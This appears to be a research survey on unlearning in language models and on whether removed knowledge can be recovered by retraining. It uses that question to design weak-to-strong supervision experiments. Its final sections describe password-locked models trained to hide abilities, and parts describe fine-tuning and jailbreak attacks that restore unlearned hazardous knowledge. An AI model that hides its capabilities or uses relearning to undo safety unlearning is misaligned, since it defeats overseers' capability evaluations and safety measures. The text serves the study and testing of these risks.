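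For a weak-to-strong experiment, the student could write its own forget set, drawing on its own knowledge and phrasing. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote forget sets that worked at least as well as GPT-4o-mini's, though Llama 3 did worse with its own biosecurity text.

### What the usual scores measure

Researchers usually call unlearning successful if accuracy on the forget questions falls to about chance (25% on four-choice questions) and accuracy on other questions hardly changes. The first version of RMU reduced the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on WMDP's biosecurity questions. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Papers still report these two measures. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes a method that beats RMU on both.

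Both scores measure behavior, so neither can show whether unlearning removed the concept or only suppressed it. Sondej and Yang tried a loss that lowered the score the model gave to the correct next word. The model stopped producing the answers but could still pick them out in multiple-choice questions. A score well below chance also suggests suppression, because a model must retain some information about the correct answers to avoid them that consistently.

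Peleg and colleagues built a more demanding test, SUITE, around four topics. One is the 1986 Challenger disaster, which they divided into 25 facts. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. A reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. An indirect question asks about "the disaster of January 1986" without naming the shuttle. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to forget the topic using only direct questions. After RMU, direct questions revealed only one of the 25 facts, but adding indirect questions raised this to 20, and reverse questions revealed all 25. After NPO, direct questions revealed four facts and reverse questions revealed 23.

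The retain score can mislead in the same way. After RMU, the Llama model scored 84% on unrelated general knowledge, down from 86%. But its accuracy on questions about the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight, fell from 44% to zero. The best of the six methods tested kept only 16%. RMU apparently tied the disruption to the capitalized spelling, since it occurred with every "Challenger," even in a question about the letters of the word, but not with lowercase "challenger."

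Even with better questions, a model could fail every one and still have the knowledge in its weights. Deeb and Roger recovered most of the accuracy lost to unlearning by retraining.

### Why stronger unlearning is not the answer

Unlearning tends to do the most collateral damage to whatever is closest to the target. In an image recognition example from *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026), plain gradient ascent (gradient difference without the retain term) cut a model's test accuracy on dogs from 89% to under 2%. Accuracy on other mammals fell from 95% to 17%, and on everything else from 93% to 76%. The paper's own method cut accuracy on dogs to 3% but kept other mammals at 91%, so a loss this large is not inevitable.

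Researchers disagree about what the retain set should contain. RMU's developers collected retain text close to the hazardous subjects but got better results with general Wikipedia articles, because training on nearby text risked teaching the model what it had just unlearned. Peleg and colleagues argue for including close neighbors so that the model learns where the target ends. When they added reverse questions to the forget set and near neighbors to the retain set, gradient difference improved at both forgetting and retention. The share of Challenger facts that any question could bring out fell from 16% to 4%, and the average retain score rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, against 51.1% for the original model. RMU still failed to hide the facts. The case for near neighbors is stronger in a weak-to-strong experiment, because the student needs related ideas intact to relearn the concept from labels.

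Stronger unlearning can greatly reduce a model's general ability without fully removing the target knowledge. Deeb and Roger reduced RMU's retain coefficient until the model's accuracy on the retain questions had dropped to 25%, but retraining still restored much of its knowledge of the historical dates it was supposed to forget.

Sondej and Yang found a closer connection between damage and suppression when they carried out 50 unlearning runs and tried to reverse each by fine-tuning. Unlearning that occurred before the loss on retained text rose by 0.1% survived, but fine-tuning could usually undo later unlearning. Their explanation is that a target fact shares representations with other knowledge, such as the meaning of "capital." If unlearning breaks these representations, fine-tuning on any text that uses them can repair them, which also restores the fact. They chose the 0.1% limit by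 trial and error, so it may not carry over to other models. But if their explanation is right, weak labels about a concept would be effective at repairing the shared representations, since even incorrect labels use them.

### Too little or too much

Too little unlearning leaves the concept in the student, where fine-tuning on weak labels can uncover it, while too much lowers the student's ceiling for reasons unrelated to the concept. If the ceiling falls below the supervisor's score, performance gap recovered (PGR) is no longer meaningful. For example, if the supervisor scores 70, the ceiling is 68 and the student scores 66, PGR is (66 − 70) / (68 − 70) = 2, even though the student is worse than its supervisor.

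Deeb and Roger's strongest runs show that a student can have both problems at once, so researchers have to check for each separately. To test whether too much of the concept remains, they can ask reverse and indirect questions, with some translated into other languages. A score clearly above chance means the unlearning is incomplete, but if the score is at chance, they still need to run the retraining test.

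To check whether unlearning has damaged the student's other abilities, researchers can test it on subjects progressively less related to the concept, as SUITE does. They can also fine-tune both the original and the unlearned student on correct labels for an unrelated task. If the unlearned student then scores lower on that task, it has lost general ability.

A student that has unlearned an unrelated concept, by the same method and at the same strength, would be a useful control. The researcher fine-tunes this student on correct labels for the target concept. Since it never unlearned the target, a lower ceiling than the original student's must come from the unlearning procedure. If its ceiling matches the original's and only the student that unlearned the target falls short, the loss is specific to the target or closely related concepts. The tests at increasing distances can help determine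 which.

### Methods that resist relearning

Ideally, unlearning would survive the later fine-tuning on weak labels. Sondej and Yang designed collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR) to avoid breaking shared representations. CIR applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the model's activations and to the gradients that flow back through it. It treats the leading directions as general knowledge and removes them before calculating each weight update. What remains should be specific to the target fact.

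Xiao and colleagues investigated why ordinary unlearning is so easy to reverse. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation in the activations. Unlearning changed the model mainly along these directions, and relearning often reversed over 90% of the change. Their simplified mathematical model predicts the share of the change along direction k that relearning will undo:

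Recovery_k ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · T)

Here σ_k² is the variance along the direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to recover by the same proportion. Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore tries to make its changes along the minor directions. Before computing the unlearning loss, it subtracts from each activation h its mean direction v₀ and the strongest principal components:

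P(h) = h − Σ ⟨h, v_k⟩ v_k, for k = 0 to K − 1

CIR filters the weight updates, whereas MCU changes what the loss measures, so researchers can combine them. Xiao and colleagues tested both with RMU and with "MLP breaking," a loss from Sondej and Yang that pushes the outputs of a model's fact-storing blocks away from their original values. In one test, they made the model unlearn all the dates in a harmless set of 20th-century events, retrained it on 80% of the dates and tested it on the rest. The scores below are percentages.

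| Method | MMLU | Dates after unlearning | Dates after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 68.4 | – |
| RMU | 56.8 | 33.0 | 64.3 |
| RMU + MCU | 52.0 | 30.8 | 54.9 |
| MLP breaking | 60.8 | 27.0 | 51.5 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 64.6 | 32.7 | 39.4 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 63.8 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

With the full combination, accuracy after retraining stayed within six points of chance, and the model lost little general knowledge. Most of the improvement came from CIR. MCU alone helped less, and on WMDP's cybersecurity questions it lowered RMU's accuracy after retraining only from 54.6% to 53.9%. Added to MLP breaking and CIR, it lowered accuracy on those questions from 37.2% to 31.6%. Removing the same number of middle or random directions instead gave about 37%, which supports the idea that the dominant directions matter. On Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, the full combination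 also resisted relearning better than MLP breaking and CIR without MCU. However, the formula implies that even minor directions recover with enough training, though Xiao and colleagues argue separately that the relearning signals along them tend to cancel out.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested ten earlier methods, not including CIR or MCU, against fine-tuning at several learning rates (which set the size of each training step), and all ten failed. One of the ten, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during unlearning. At the lowest rate, it held accuracy on biosecurity questions to 31% for 510 steps, but at ten times that rate, accuracy passed 60% in about 66 steps.

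Some methods of making a model resist relearning would ruin a weak-to-strong experiment even if they worked. Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef, rescales parts of the network so that its answers stay the same but further training diverges. A student treated this way could not learn from weak labels at all. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) describes meta-unlearning, which makes a model lose related knowledge it had retained when someone fine-tunes it on the forgotten material. Weak labels about the concept could trigger this loss, and the student's failure would then look like evidence that weak supervision doesn't work. A researcher using any resistant method should check that the student still learns an unrelated new task as quickly as the original model did.

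CIR and MCU are better candidates because they target specific knowledge and leave the rest of the model trainable. But their tests used separate facts. Sondej and Yang warn that treating common representations as irrelevant may fail for tendencies such as deceptiveness, which can appear across many kinds of text. It could also fail for a general rule, the kind of concept a student would need to relearn from examples. If a model uses the rule in many contexts, the rule's representation may lie along the dominant directions that both methods are designed to leave unchanged.

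## Testing whether the concept is still in the weights

Deeb and Roger's 2024 paper introduced a retraining test to tell whether knowledge has been removed or only suppressed. The test works well for separate facts. Later studies have examined which training data bring knowledge back, how quickly they do so, and how much a model that never had the knowledge would gain from the same training.

### What removal means

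Deeb and Roger define removal by asking what would have happened if the answer had been different. Suppose the World Health Organization had dated from 1949 instead of 1948, and the model had learned that in pretraining. If unlearning really removes the date, the final weights should give no clue about which of the two the model originally learned:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the true answer, θ is the model's weights after training, and U is the unlearning method. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The definition covers only answers that are practically impossible to guess. A model with even basic knowledge of history can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and unlearning need not remove that ability.

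Measuring this directly would mean training many copies of a model on different versions of history. Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack instead:

1. Collect facts that reveal almost nothing about each other, and split them at random into a training set T and a test set V.
2. Unlearn all of them, T and V alike.
3. Retrain the model on T, with the correct answers.
4. Score it on V.

Retraining on T cannot teach the model the facts in V. But if unlearning only made the model stop answering questions of this kind, retraining may reverse that for T and V together, and the answers to V return. Deeb and Roger call the attack retraining on T, or RTT. The best unlearning method, U*, is the one that leaves the strongest attacker with the lowest accuracy, averaged over random splits:

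U* = argmin_U max_Attack E[Accuracy_V(Attack_T(U(θ)))]

A high score on V means the knowledge was still in the weights. A low score is much less informative, because RTT is only one possible attack and may have failed to reach knowledge that was still there. For example, a method that hid each fact in a different part of the network might defeat RTT without removing anything.

### How much came back

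Deeb and Roger ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B. Three of their four datasets contained information the model had learned in pretraining: the years of major 20th-century events, academic questions from MMLU, and a filtered version of the WMDP benchmark. In each case T had 628 facts and V had 157. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but used multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, because unlearning should apply to a fact, not just to one way of writing it.

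They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on the retain questions fell by no more than 5%, then calculated a recovery rate:

Recovery rate = A_unlearned / A_original

Each A is the score that a model reaches on V once it has been retrained on T.

The original model also goes through RTT because practice with the question format can raise a score by itself. On the three pretraining datasets, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. RTT also restored most of the lost accuracy in the Zephyr model that RMU's developers released.

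The recovery rate does not fall to zero when the knowledge is gone. Suppose the original model scores 68% on four-choice questions after RTT. A model with no knowledge left would still guess 25% correctly, for a recovery rate of 0.37. Subtracting chance from both scores gives a stricter figure. In this example, a recovery rate of 0.88 means a score of about 60%, which is 81% of the original model's advantage over guessing, so most of the knowledge is still there.

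The scores also reflect what a well-equipped attacker could achieve. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, trained for six passes through the data, and reported the best result on V. They repeated this with a second choice of V and estimated the uncertainty at no more than about 5.5 percentage points.

Sondej and Yang instead attribute the result to the 5% loss on retained material that Deeb and Roger allowed, which is far above Sondej and Yang's own limit of 0.1%. Deeb and Roger's other runs can't settle this because they allowed even larger losses of 10%, 30% and 100%. The 88% figure is therefore good evidence about three common methods at their usual strength, but it doesn't show that removal is impossible.

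### The birthdays correction

The fourth dataset consisted of invented people with random years of birth, so that the facts were certain to be independent. The model could not have learned these facts in pretraining, so Deeb and Roger first fine-tuned it on them. In the first version of the paper, RTT recovered these facts too.

A reviewer then asked about duplicate names. Some names did appear more than once, with different birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had not intended. When they replaced the duplicates and repeated the experiment, the recovery rate fell below 35% for gradient difference and training on incorrect answers, but stayed high for RMU. The results for the three pretraining datasets still held.

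A recovery rate below 35% is close to what complete removal would give. Deeb and Roger ran RTT on a control model that had never learned the birthdays, and its best score was 31.2%. If the model that had learned them scored close to 100%, a recovery rate of 35% would be less than four points above the control's best score, which is within the test's margin of error.

Another of their experiments makes it less likely that RTT cannot recover fine-tuned facts. They taught a model the birthdays while allowing only the first half of its layers to change, until it reached 98% accuracy. They then unlearned some of the birthdays while allowing only the second half to change, so the facts must still have been in the first half. The retain set contained other people's birthdays, which forced the model to hide particular people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general. Accuracy dropped to 35% on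 the forget set and was 82% on the retain set. RTT quickly brought the forget set back to 83%. Since RTT can recover hidden birthdays, its failure in the corrected experiment suggests that two of the methods had removed most of the birthdays in that one.

Deeb and Roger suspect that planted facts are easier to remove because fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. But the birthdays were also random and unconnected to anything else the model knew, which might explain the result too, and a single dataset cannot separate the two explanations. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image-and-text models. It compares real faces with synthetic identities, and real landmarks with fictitious ones that the researchers had taught by fine-tuning. In both comparisons, accuracy on the planted knowledge fell much faster during unlearning.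 The paper also notes that many unlearning methods amount to fine-tuning in reverse, which may undo fine-tuning directly but be a poor way to undo pretraining.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, raises another problem, catastrophic forgetting, in which models easily lose recently fine-tuned knowledge when they train on anything else. So when a score falls during unlearning, some of the loss may have nothing to do with the unlearning method.

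This matters for choosing the concept in a weak-to-strong experiment. A method that passed RTT on an invented concept planted by fine-tuning could still fail on one learned in pretraining, and the experiment is meant to address leakage from pretraining. Planting a concept would be convenient, though, because the researcher would know exactly what the student had learned.

### Which training data bring knowledge back

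RTT uses questions closely matched to the test. Training on much less relevant material can also restore a score, as Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B, an open language model, unlearn research abstracts and computer code over 100 successive requests. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to zero. They then fine-tuned the model on the forget set itself, on retained text from the same domain, or on unrelated general text. The training data ranged from 10% to 100% of the size of the forget set.

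| Amount of data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

*Accuracy on the forget set after retraining, in percent.*

The first column is the least informative about retention, because training on the forget set can teach it again. Training on unrelated text could not reteach the forget set, yet it brought accuracy back to within about 13 points of the original. This does not show that the model still remembered those abstracts and programs, because unlearning had probably broken its general ability to handle text, and repairing that would raise its score on almost any document. In a similar run at a slightly lower learning rate, accuracy on retained text also collapsed, to 6.2%. A comparison with a model that had never seen the forget set would have shown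 how much of the 65.7% accuracy required memory.

Tests that change the weights little or not at all detected none of this knowledge. Xu and colleagues tried paraphrased prompts, a jailbreak prompt, five worked examples from the forget set, and storing the weights at lower precision. None raised accuracy above 0.03%, while fine-tuning on the forget set raised it to 78.2%. A researcher who checked only by prompting would have concluded that the model had no leftover knowledge.

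Xu and colleagues also looked for a warning sign inside the model. For each layer, they found the two directions along which the original model's activations varied most, then measured how far the average activation had moved in that plane. The mean PCA distance averages this movement over all L layers:

PCA distance = (1/L) · Σ ‖pᵢ(new) − pᵢ(original)‖

At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, unlearning cut accuracy on the forget set to 9.1% and moved the activations a distance of 11.5. Retraining on the forget set raised accuracy to 80.0% and reduced the distance to 1.4. At a learning rate six times as high, unlearning cut accuracy to about zero and moved the activations a distance of 133. Retraining then raised accuracy to only 2.1% and reduced the distance to only 105. Both models had very low forget accuracy before retraining, but the first model's much smaller distance already indicated that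 it would recover.

A large distance does not show that the concept was removed cleanly. The model that failed to recover had also lost its accuracy on retained text, which would make it useless as a student for weak-label training. Xu and colleagues found a less damaging case, which they call seemingly irreversible, using a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 37.8%, and retraining on half of the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. Accuracy on retained text had still dropped by 9.6 points. They also did not retrain this model on any of the forget set, the data that restored accuracy fastest in their other experiments.

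Some of Xu and colleagues' models scored higher after retraining than they had before unlearning. With one variant of negative preference optimization, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 77.6% after unlearning, then rose to 83.8% after retraining. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may help a model learn more general patterns. A simpler explanation is that the model had extra training on the text used to test it. They compared it with the original model, which had not had the same retraining. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate corrects for this difference.

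### Similar wording matters more than a shared subject

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* tests whether text about a forgotten subject is the best reminder of it. The researchers used TOFU, a dataset of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. They made a Llama 2 model unlearn ten of the authors, then tried to recover those authors' full names with two kinds of fine-tuning data. One set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked, in similar wording, for the full names of different authors.

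They measured how alike two sentences are by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other:

Similarity(s₁, s₂) = 1 − edits(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

The full-name questions about other people had an average similarity of 0.45 to the target questions, compared with 0.23 for questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, even long fine-tuning on questions about the same authors recovered none of the names, while only a few updates on the full-name questions brought them back.

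An answer in this dataset consists of a stock phrase ("The author's full name is") followed by the name. As unlearning went on, the model's loss rose faster on the stock phrases than on the names. Fine-tuning on similar sentences restored the phrase, which led the model to produce the name again. When the researchers paraphrased the forget questions before unlearning, which cut their average similarity to the fine-tuning questions to 0.22, fine-tuning no longer restored the names after 50 unlearning steps.

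TOFU facts are planted by fine-tuning, so the birthdays correction is a reason for caution here. The paper also tests real knowledge of Harry Potter. Even 20 paragraphs of "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored the original answers about as well as passages on Harry Potter or on wizards in general. However, that test measured word overlap with the original model's answers, which can rise partly because the model has recovered its old phrasing.

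The effect of wording helps explain why RTT is such a strong test. The questions in T and V share a multiple-choice format, so training on T restores whatever the model needs to answer in that format. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) criticizes fine-tuning tests on related grounds, arguing that their results depend on whether the tester happens to use the right format. Someone planning a weak-to-strong experiment can avoid this problem by running RTT in the format the weak labels will use.

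Relevant data still seem to undo more of the unlearning overall. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), a comparison of many unlearning methods, finds that fine-tuning on the forgotten domain reverses more unlearning than fine-tuning on school mathematics or standard language tasks. Some methods hold up fairly well even against relevant data. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tested JensUn, the predecessor of JensUn++, by retraining on two of five forgotten topics and asking 60 questions about the other three. The model answered 3 correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. Within a single topic, retraining on 10 of 20 questions let it answer only one of the other 10. These tests are small, but recovery was far below the near-complete recovery that Deeb and Roger found. The increase between 200 and 600 steps also shows that a short retraining test can miss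 some of the knowledge that remains.

### Relearning speed needs a baseline

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that RTT does not suit abilities such as coding, because training on the examples in T would teach the model to answer those in V. An alternative is to measure how fast the model relearns the ability, but this requires a comparison model that was never exposed to it.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares two models. One had seen the target knowledge in pretraining and then unlearned it with RMU, while the other was pretrained on data strictly filtered to remove that knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned both on an equal mixture of forget and retain text until they matched an ordinary model. The RMU model needed 50 steps (13 million tokens of forget text), and the filtered model needed seven times as many, 350 steps (92 million tokens). A gap this large is hard to explain unless RMU left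 a good deal of the knowledge in the weights. Lee and colleagues found the same kind of difference in their arithmetic experiment.

Slow relearning does not prove that a concept was removed either. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trains a network on an artificial grammar with several levels of rules, fine-tunes it on a version with half the rules deleted, and measures how long the deleted rules take to return. Longer fine-tuning made them slower to return. The lowest-level rules took more steps to relearn than an untrained network needed to learn them. Those rules are very easy to learn from scratch, but the fine-tuned network first had to undo its suppression of them.

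If unlearning has pushed the probability of correct answers far below chance, a weak-to-strong student may relearn more slowly than a control that was never exposed to the concept. This could easily mislead a tester into concluding that the student retained nothing. Recording the whole learning curve helps, because a long flat stretch followed by a sudden recovery would suggest suppression. However, I(U(θ); Y) could be above zero even if this pattern doesn't appear.

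An untrained network is a suitable baseline for a toy grammar, but a language model with random weights would be slow to learn a scientific concept mainly because it would have to learn English first.

### Is a clean gap quick to fill?

A reader raised a harder objection with Roger about Harry Potter. Even if unlearning removed a concept completely, the model might relearn it quickly because it still has all the related knowledge. A control model that was never exposed to the concept helps address this objection because it has that related knowledge too.

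In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) made image classifiers unlearn one category of picture, then tried to restore it without using any real images. A classifier's last layer takes a list of numbers that represents a picture and assigns the picture to a category. They fed this layer random numbers, relabeled the inputs it classified with the least confidence as the forgotten category, and retrained only that layer.

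They did the same to models trained from scratch without the category. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, these models' accuracy on the missing category rose from 0% to an average of 32.7%, and reached 54.1% for one category. The features they had learned from the other nine categories were evidently enough to distinguish many pictures of the missing one. The objection is partly right, since a model can learn a good deal of a concept it was never trained on from the other concepts in its training data.

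The control makes it possible to subtract this effect. Dehghani and colleagues first combine two quantities into a relearning score (RS). R_f is the gain in accuracy on the forgotten category, and R_r is 1 minus any loss on the others:

RS = 2 · R_r · R_f / (R_r + R_f)

ΔRS = RS(unlearned model) − RS(never-exposed model)

Average accuracy recovered to 95.2% with the unlearning method DELETE and to 33.2% with another method, SCRUB. The average accuracies give an RS of about 0.96 for DELETE and 0.49 for both SCRUB and the never-exposed models, so ΔRS is about 0.47 for DELETE and close to zero for SCRUB. SCRUB's recovery on this test is not evidence of retained knowledge, because a model that never saw the category recovers just as well. However, this result covers only one attack on image classifiers, and SCRUB was the method most vulnerable to relearning in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*.

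Comparing the unlearned model with one retrained without the forgotten data can also reveal traces, without any relearning. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, slightly altered forgotten images and looked for cases where the unlearned model still recognized the altered image but the retrained model did not. They found such traces for over 7% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images.

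A never-exposed control does not fully answer the objection, because removing a concept might leave a distinctive gap in the weights that a never-exposed model would lack. For independent facts, the definition of removal resolves this problem. If the gap differs depending on whether the answer was 1948 or 1949, the weights still carry information about the answer, and the fact has not been removed. If the gap is the same either way, no amount of training on other facts can reveal the date. RTT therefore remains valid for these facts however quickly the model relearns.

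Even so, the test requires the facts to be independent, and researchers can check this only with a model that was never trained on them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* includes this check: a model trained without the ten authors produced none of their names at any point in 47 steps, with either kind of fine-tuning data. Deeb and Roger could run the check for the invented birthdays but not for real history, because they had no version of Llama 3 trained without 20th-century history.

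For a rule, there is no equally clean answer, because a test of speed cannot separate leftover knowledge from the shape of the gap.

### From correct labels to weak ones

Most of these experiments retrained the model on correct answers or genuine text, so they do not measure how much knowledge weak labels would restore. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) studies imperfections in the text used for unlearning, not in the labels used afterward. The claims below about weak labels are therefore inferences.

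Weak labels will probably restore much of the student's score on the concept. In two of the studies, filler text and unrelated documents restored scores even though they contain no correct answers about it. Similar wording had a larger effect than a shared subject, and a weakly labeled question has the same wording whether its label is right or wrong. If unlearning mainly stopped the student from answering a certain type of question, a wrong label might be almost as effective as a right one at getting it to answer again.

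But errors could also hold recovery back. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, about 188 of the 628 labels in a training set like Deeb and Roger's would be wrong. When the student's weights still contain the right answer, each wrong label trains it to give a different one. Training on incorrect answers is itself an unlearning method, though a fairly weak one. A supervisor's mistakes also tend to follow a pattern, which a student can learn. Finally, Deeb and Roger used the true answers to V to pick the best learning rate and stopping point, which someone with only weak labels cannot do. RTT with correct labels is thus best read as an estimate of how much knowledge is available to recover, and weak labels may well recover less.

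The closest existing evidence comes from password-locked models, which researchers train to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. A small change to RTT would give a more direct measurement. The researcher would make three copies of the unlearned student and retrain them on the same questions in T, one with correct labels, one with the supervisor's labels and one with random labels. The facts in V are independent of those in T, so no copy could learn the answers to V from its labels. The copy with random labels would show how much knowledge returns from practice with the questions alone, and the difference between it and the copy with the supervisor's labels would show how much the supervisor's partly correct answers add.

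## Weak labels given to students with hidden abilities

Searches up to December 2026 found no published study that unlearns a concept in a strong model and then fine-tunes it on a weaker model's labels. Some of the closest experiments unlearn a concept and then help the model recover it, but with correct answers or expert feedback instead of weak labels. Others use weak labels, but on models that researchers have trained to hide an ability.

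### Help after unlearning

Zhao and colleagues' study of unlearned algorithms includes a test close to weak supervision, in which a copy of the unlearned model, which had no extra knowledge, commented on the model's failed attempts. Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded in 20.5% of attempts without comments, 30.1% with comments from a copy of itself and 36.6% with comments from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model. But in all three cases it recovered only 10 of the 20 algorithms. Feedback seems to have helped mainly by keeping the model working, since without it the model's reasoning grew shorter with each failure and it often gave up. The comments did not change the model's weights, so the result provides little evidence about training on weak labels.

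In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) did change the weights, but their supervisor was stronger than the student. They wanted an AI "novice" that people could practice teaching. From 2,074 multiple-choice questions on Python, they picked 16 programming concepts and made Mistral-7B unlearn up to half of the questions on each. They kept another 730 questions on the same concepts for testing. Accuracy fell from about 85% to about 75% after the lightest unlearning and to below 50% after the heaviest.

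They then retrained the student model either on the correct answers to the forgotten questions or on explanations from a coach, DeepSeek-V3.2, which corrected the student's mistakes in conversation. Both methods restored part of the lost accuracy, and the remaining gap was larger after heavier unlearning. Replacing the coach with a model smaller than the student would bring this very close to the missing experiment, though it would still need a control model that was never exposed to the forgotten material.

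*COLUR* (2025) trains on unreliable labels after unlearning, but its goal is to repair a classifier that has learned from mislabeled data. It refines the labels in the same noisy dataset before relearning from them, and relies most on those that two models agree on with high confidence. A weak-to-strong experiment would normally leave the supervisor's mistakes in place, because it studies how the student responds to them.

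### How to lock an ability behind a password

The most detailed evidence on weak labels and hidden abilities comes from Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They wanted to know whether fine-tuning can reveal an ability that a model has but does not show. Since few natural examples are known, they made their own by training a model on two sets of answers to the same kind of problem:

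D_lock = {(x, weak answer to x)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer to x)}

The model solves problem x as well as it can when the prompt contains the password, and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the weak examples contained some other phrase in its place, so that the model would use its full ability only when given the correct password.

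| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitates | Good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | reference explanations |
| Academic questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | correct answers |

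Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the locked models on new problems without using the password. They ran each experiment with three random seeds and measured the share of problems the model solved. They used the same model's score with the password as the ceiling.

### Good demonstrations and poor ones

A few good demonstrations usually recovered most of the hidden performance. On the three tasks with long answers, one was often enough, and 512 were not much better than four. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorize. Scores came close to the ceiling on every task except explaining errors in code. On that task, the strong answers came from a model trained by reinforcement learning, which did better than a model could by learning from the reference explanations.

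Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the students on demonstrations from Llama 7B, which performs worse than the students could at full ability but better than they did while hiding it. After training, the students outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below their full ability. This is weak-to-strong generalization by the usual definition, with a PGR between 0 and 1. But the students already had the ability before they saw any of Llama's answers, so they outperformed their supervisor by recovering that ability rather than learning a new one.

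When the demonstrations were often wrong, or when the student could not imitate them well, its performance stayed lower however many it received. One possible explanation is that good and poor demonstrations have different effects. One good solution may be enough to show the student which of its existing behaviors to use, while adding more of Llama's solutions gives a more precise description of how Llama behaves, including its mistakes. More solutions would let a student average out random mistakes but would not remove a bias, and Burns and colleagues point out that weak labels have a specific bias that comes from what the weak model cannot do.

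Stopping training early didn't help much either. The locked models showed an early peak in accuracy like the one in reward modeling only on MATH with Llama 7B's solutions, and that peak was small.

Greenblatt and colleagues tried a variation in which a second password made the model imitate the supervisor. Fine-tuning on the supervisor's answers then brought the student to the supervisor's level faster and more exactly. Students seem to copy a weak supervisor more closely when they have already learned to imitate it. Training on incorrect answers, a common unlearning method, could have a similar effect if the wrong answers resemble the supervisor's mistakes, though nobody seems to have tested this.

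As a check, the researchers fine-tuned the locked models on answers from the same weak model they were already imitating. Accuracy still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The effect was much smaller than that of good demonstrations, and it was strongest with four times as many passes through the data. Fine-tuning can therefore partly unlock a model without supplying any information about the right answers. Training a copy of the student on random labels would measure this effect.

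All these scores may be slightly too high because Greenblatt and colleagues, like Deeb and Roger, used the true answers to choose how long to train.

### From one subject to another

Fine-tuning a password-locked model on one kind of problem can also restore its performance on other kinds. Greenblatt and colleagues divided MATH into algebra, geometry and number problems, and separately by difficulty, and divided MMLU into broad groups such as biology and law. They then fine-tuned on 512 good demonstrations from one group and tested on the others. Performance usually rose as high as it did with demonstrations from every group, though on MMLU this depended on the subject. Recovery also carried over between coding and mathematics, and even when each group had its own password.

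This suggests testing an unlearned student on a part of the concept that the weak labels never cover. A sharp rise there would suggest that the labels had restored access to a general ability. It would not prove this, because a model can also learn some geometry from practicing algebra, and with the locked models the researchers knew in advance that the ability was there. Those tests also used good demonstrations, so it is still unknown how far recovery from weak labels would spread.

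### Locked from the start

Fine-tuning tends to make shallow changes, so a lock added by fine-tuning might be unusually easy to open. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small networks of 18 million parameters on the toy task of applying a sequence of simple functions to four numbers. The weak behavior left the numbers unchanged for 16 of the 32 functions. Some networks learned both the weak and the correct behavior from the beginning, while others first learned to apply all the functions correctly and were locked afterward.

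Networks locked from the beginning needed two to four times as much data as networks locked afterward to unlock to the same extent, though the amount was still small. An unlearned student is more like the networks locked afterward, since it also learned the concept normally and was then trained to behave otherwise. A future model with an ability it had never shown anyone might be more like the networks locked from the beginning. If so, experiments with unlearned students would make such abilities look easier to elicit than they are.

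### How a lock differs from unlearning

With a locked model, the researcher knows the ability is intact because typing the password brings it back without changing the weights. The score with the password also gives a ceiling unaffected by unlearning damage. An unlearned student has no password, and its score before unlearning shows only what it could once do. Unlearning may have removed some of the knowledge and made some of what remains unusable.

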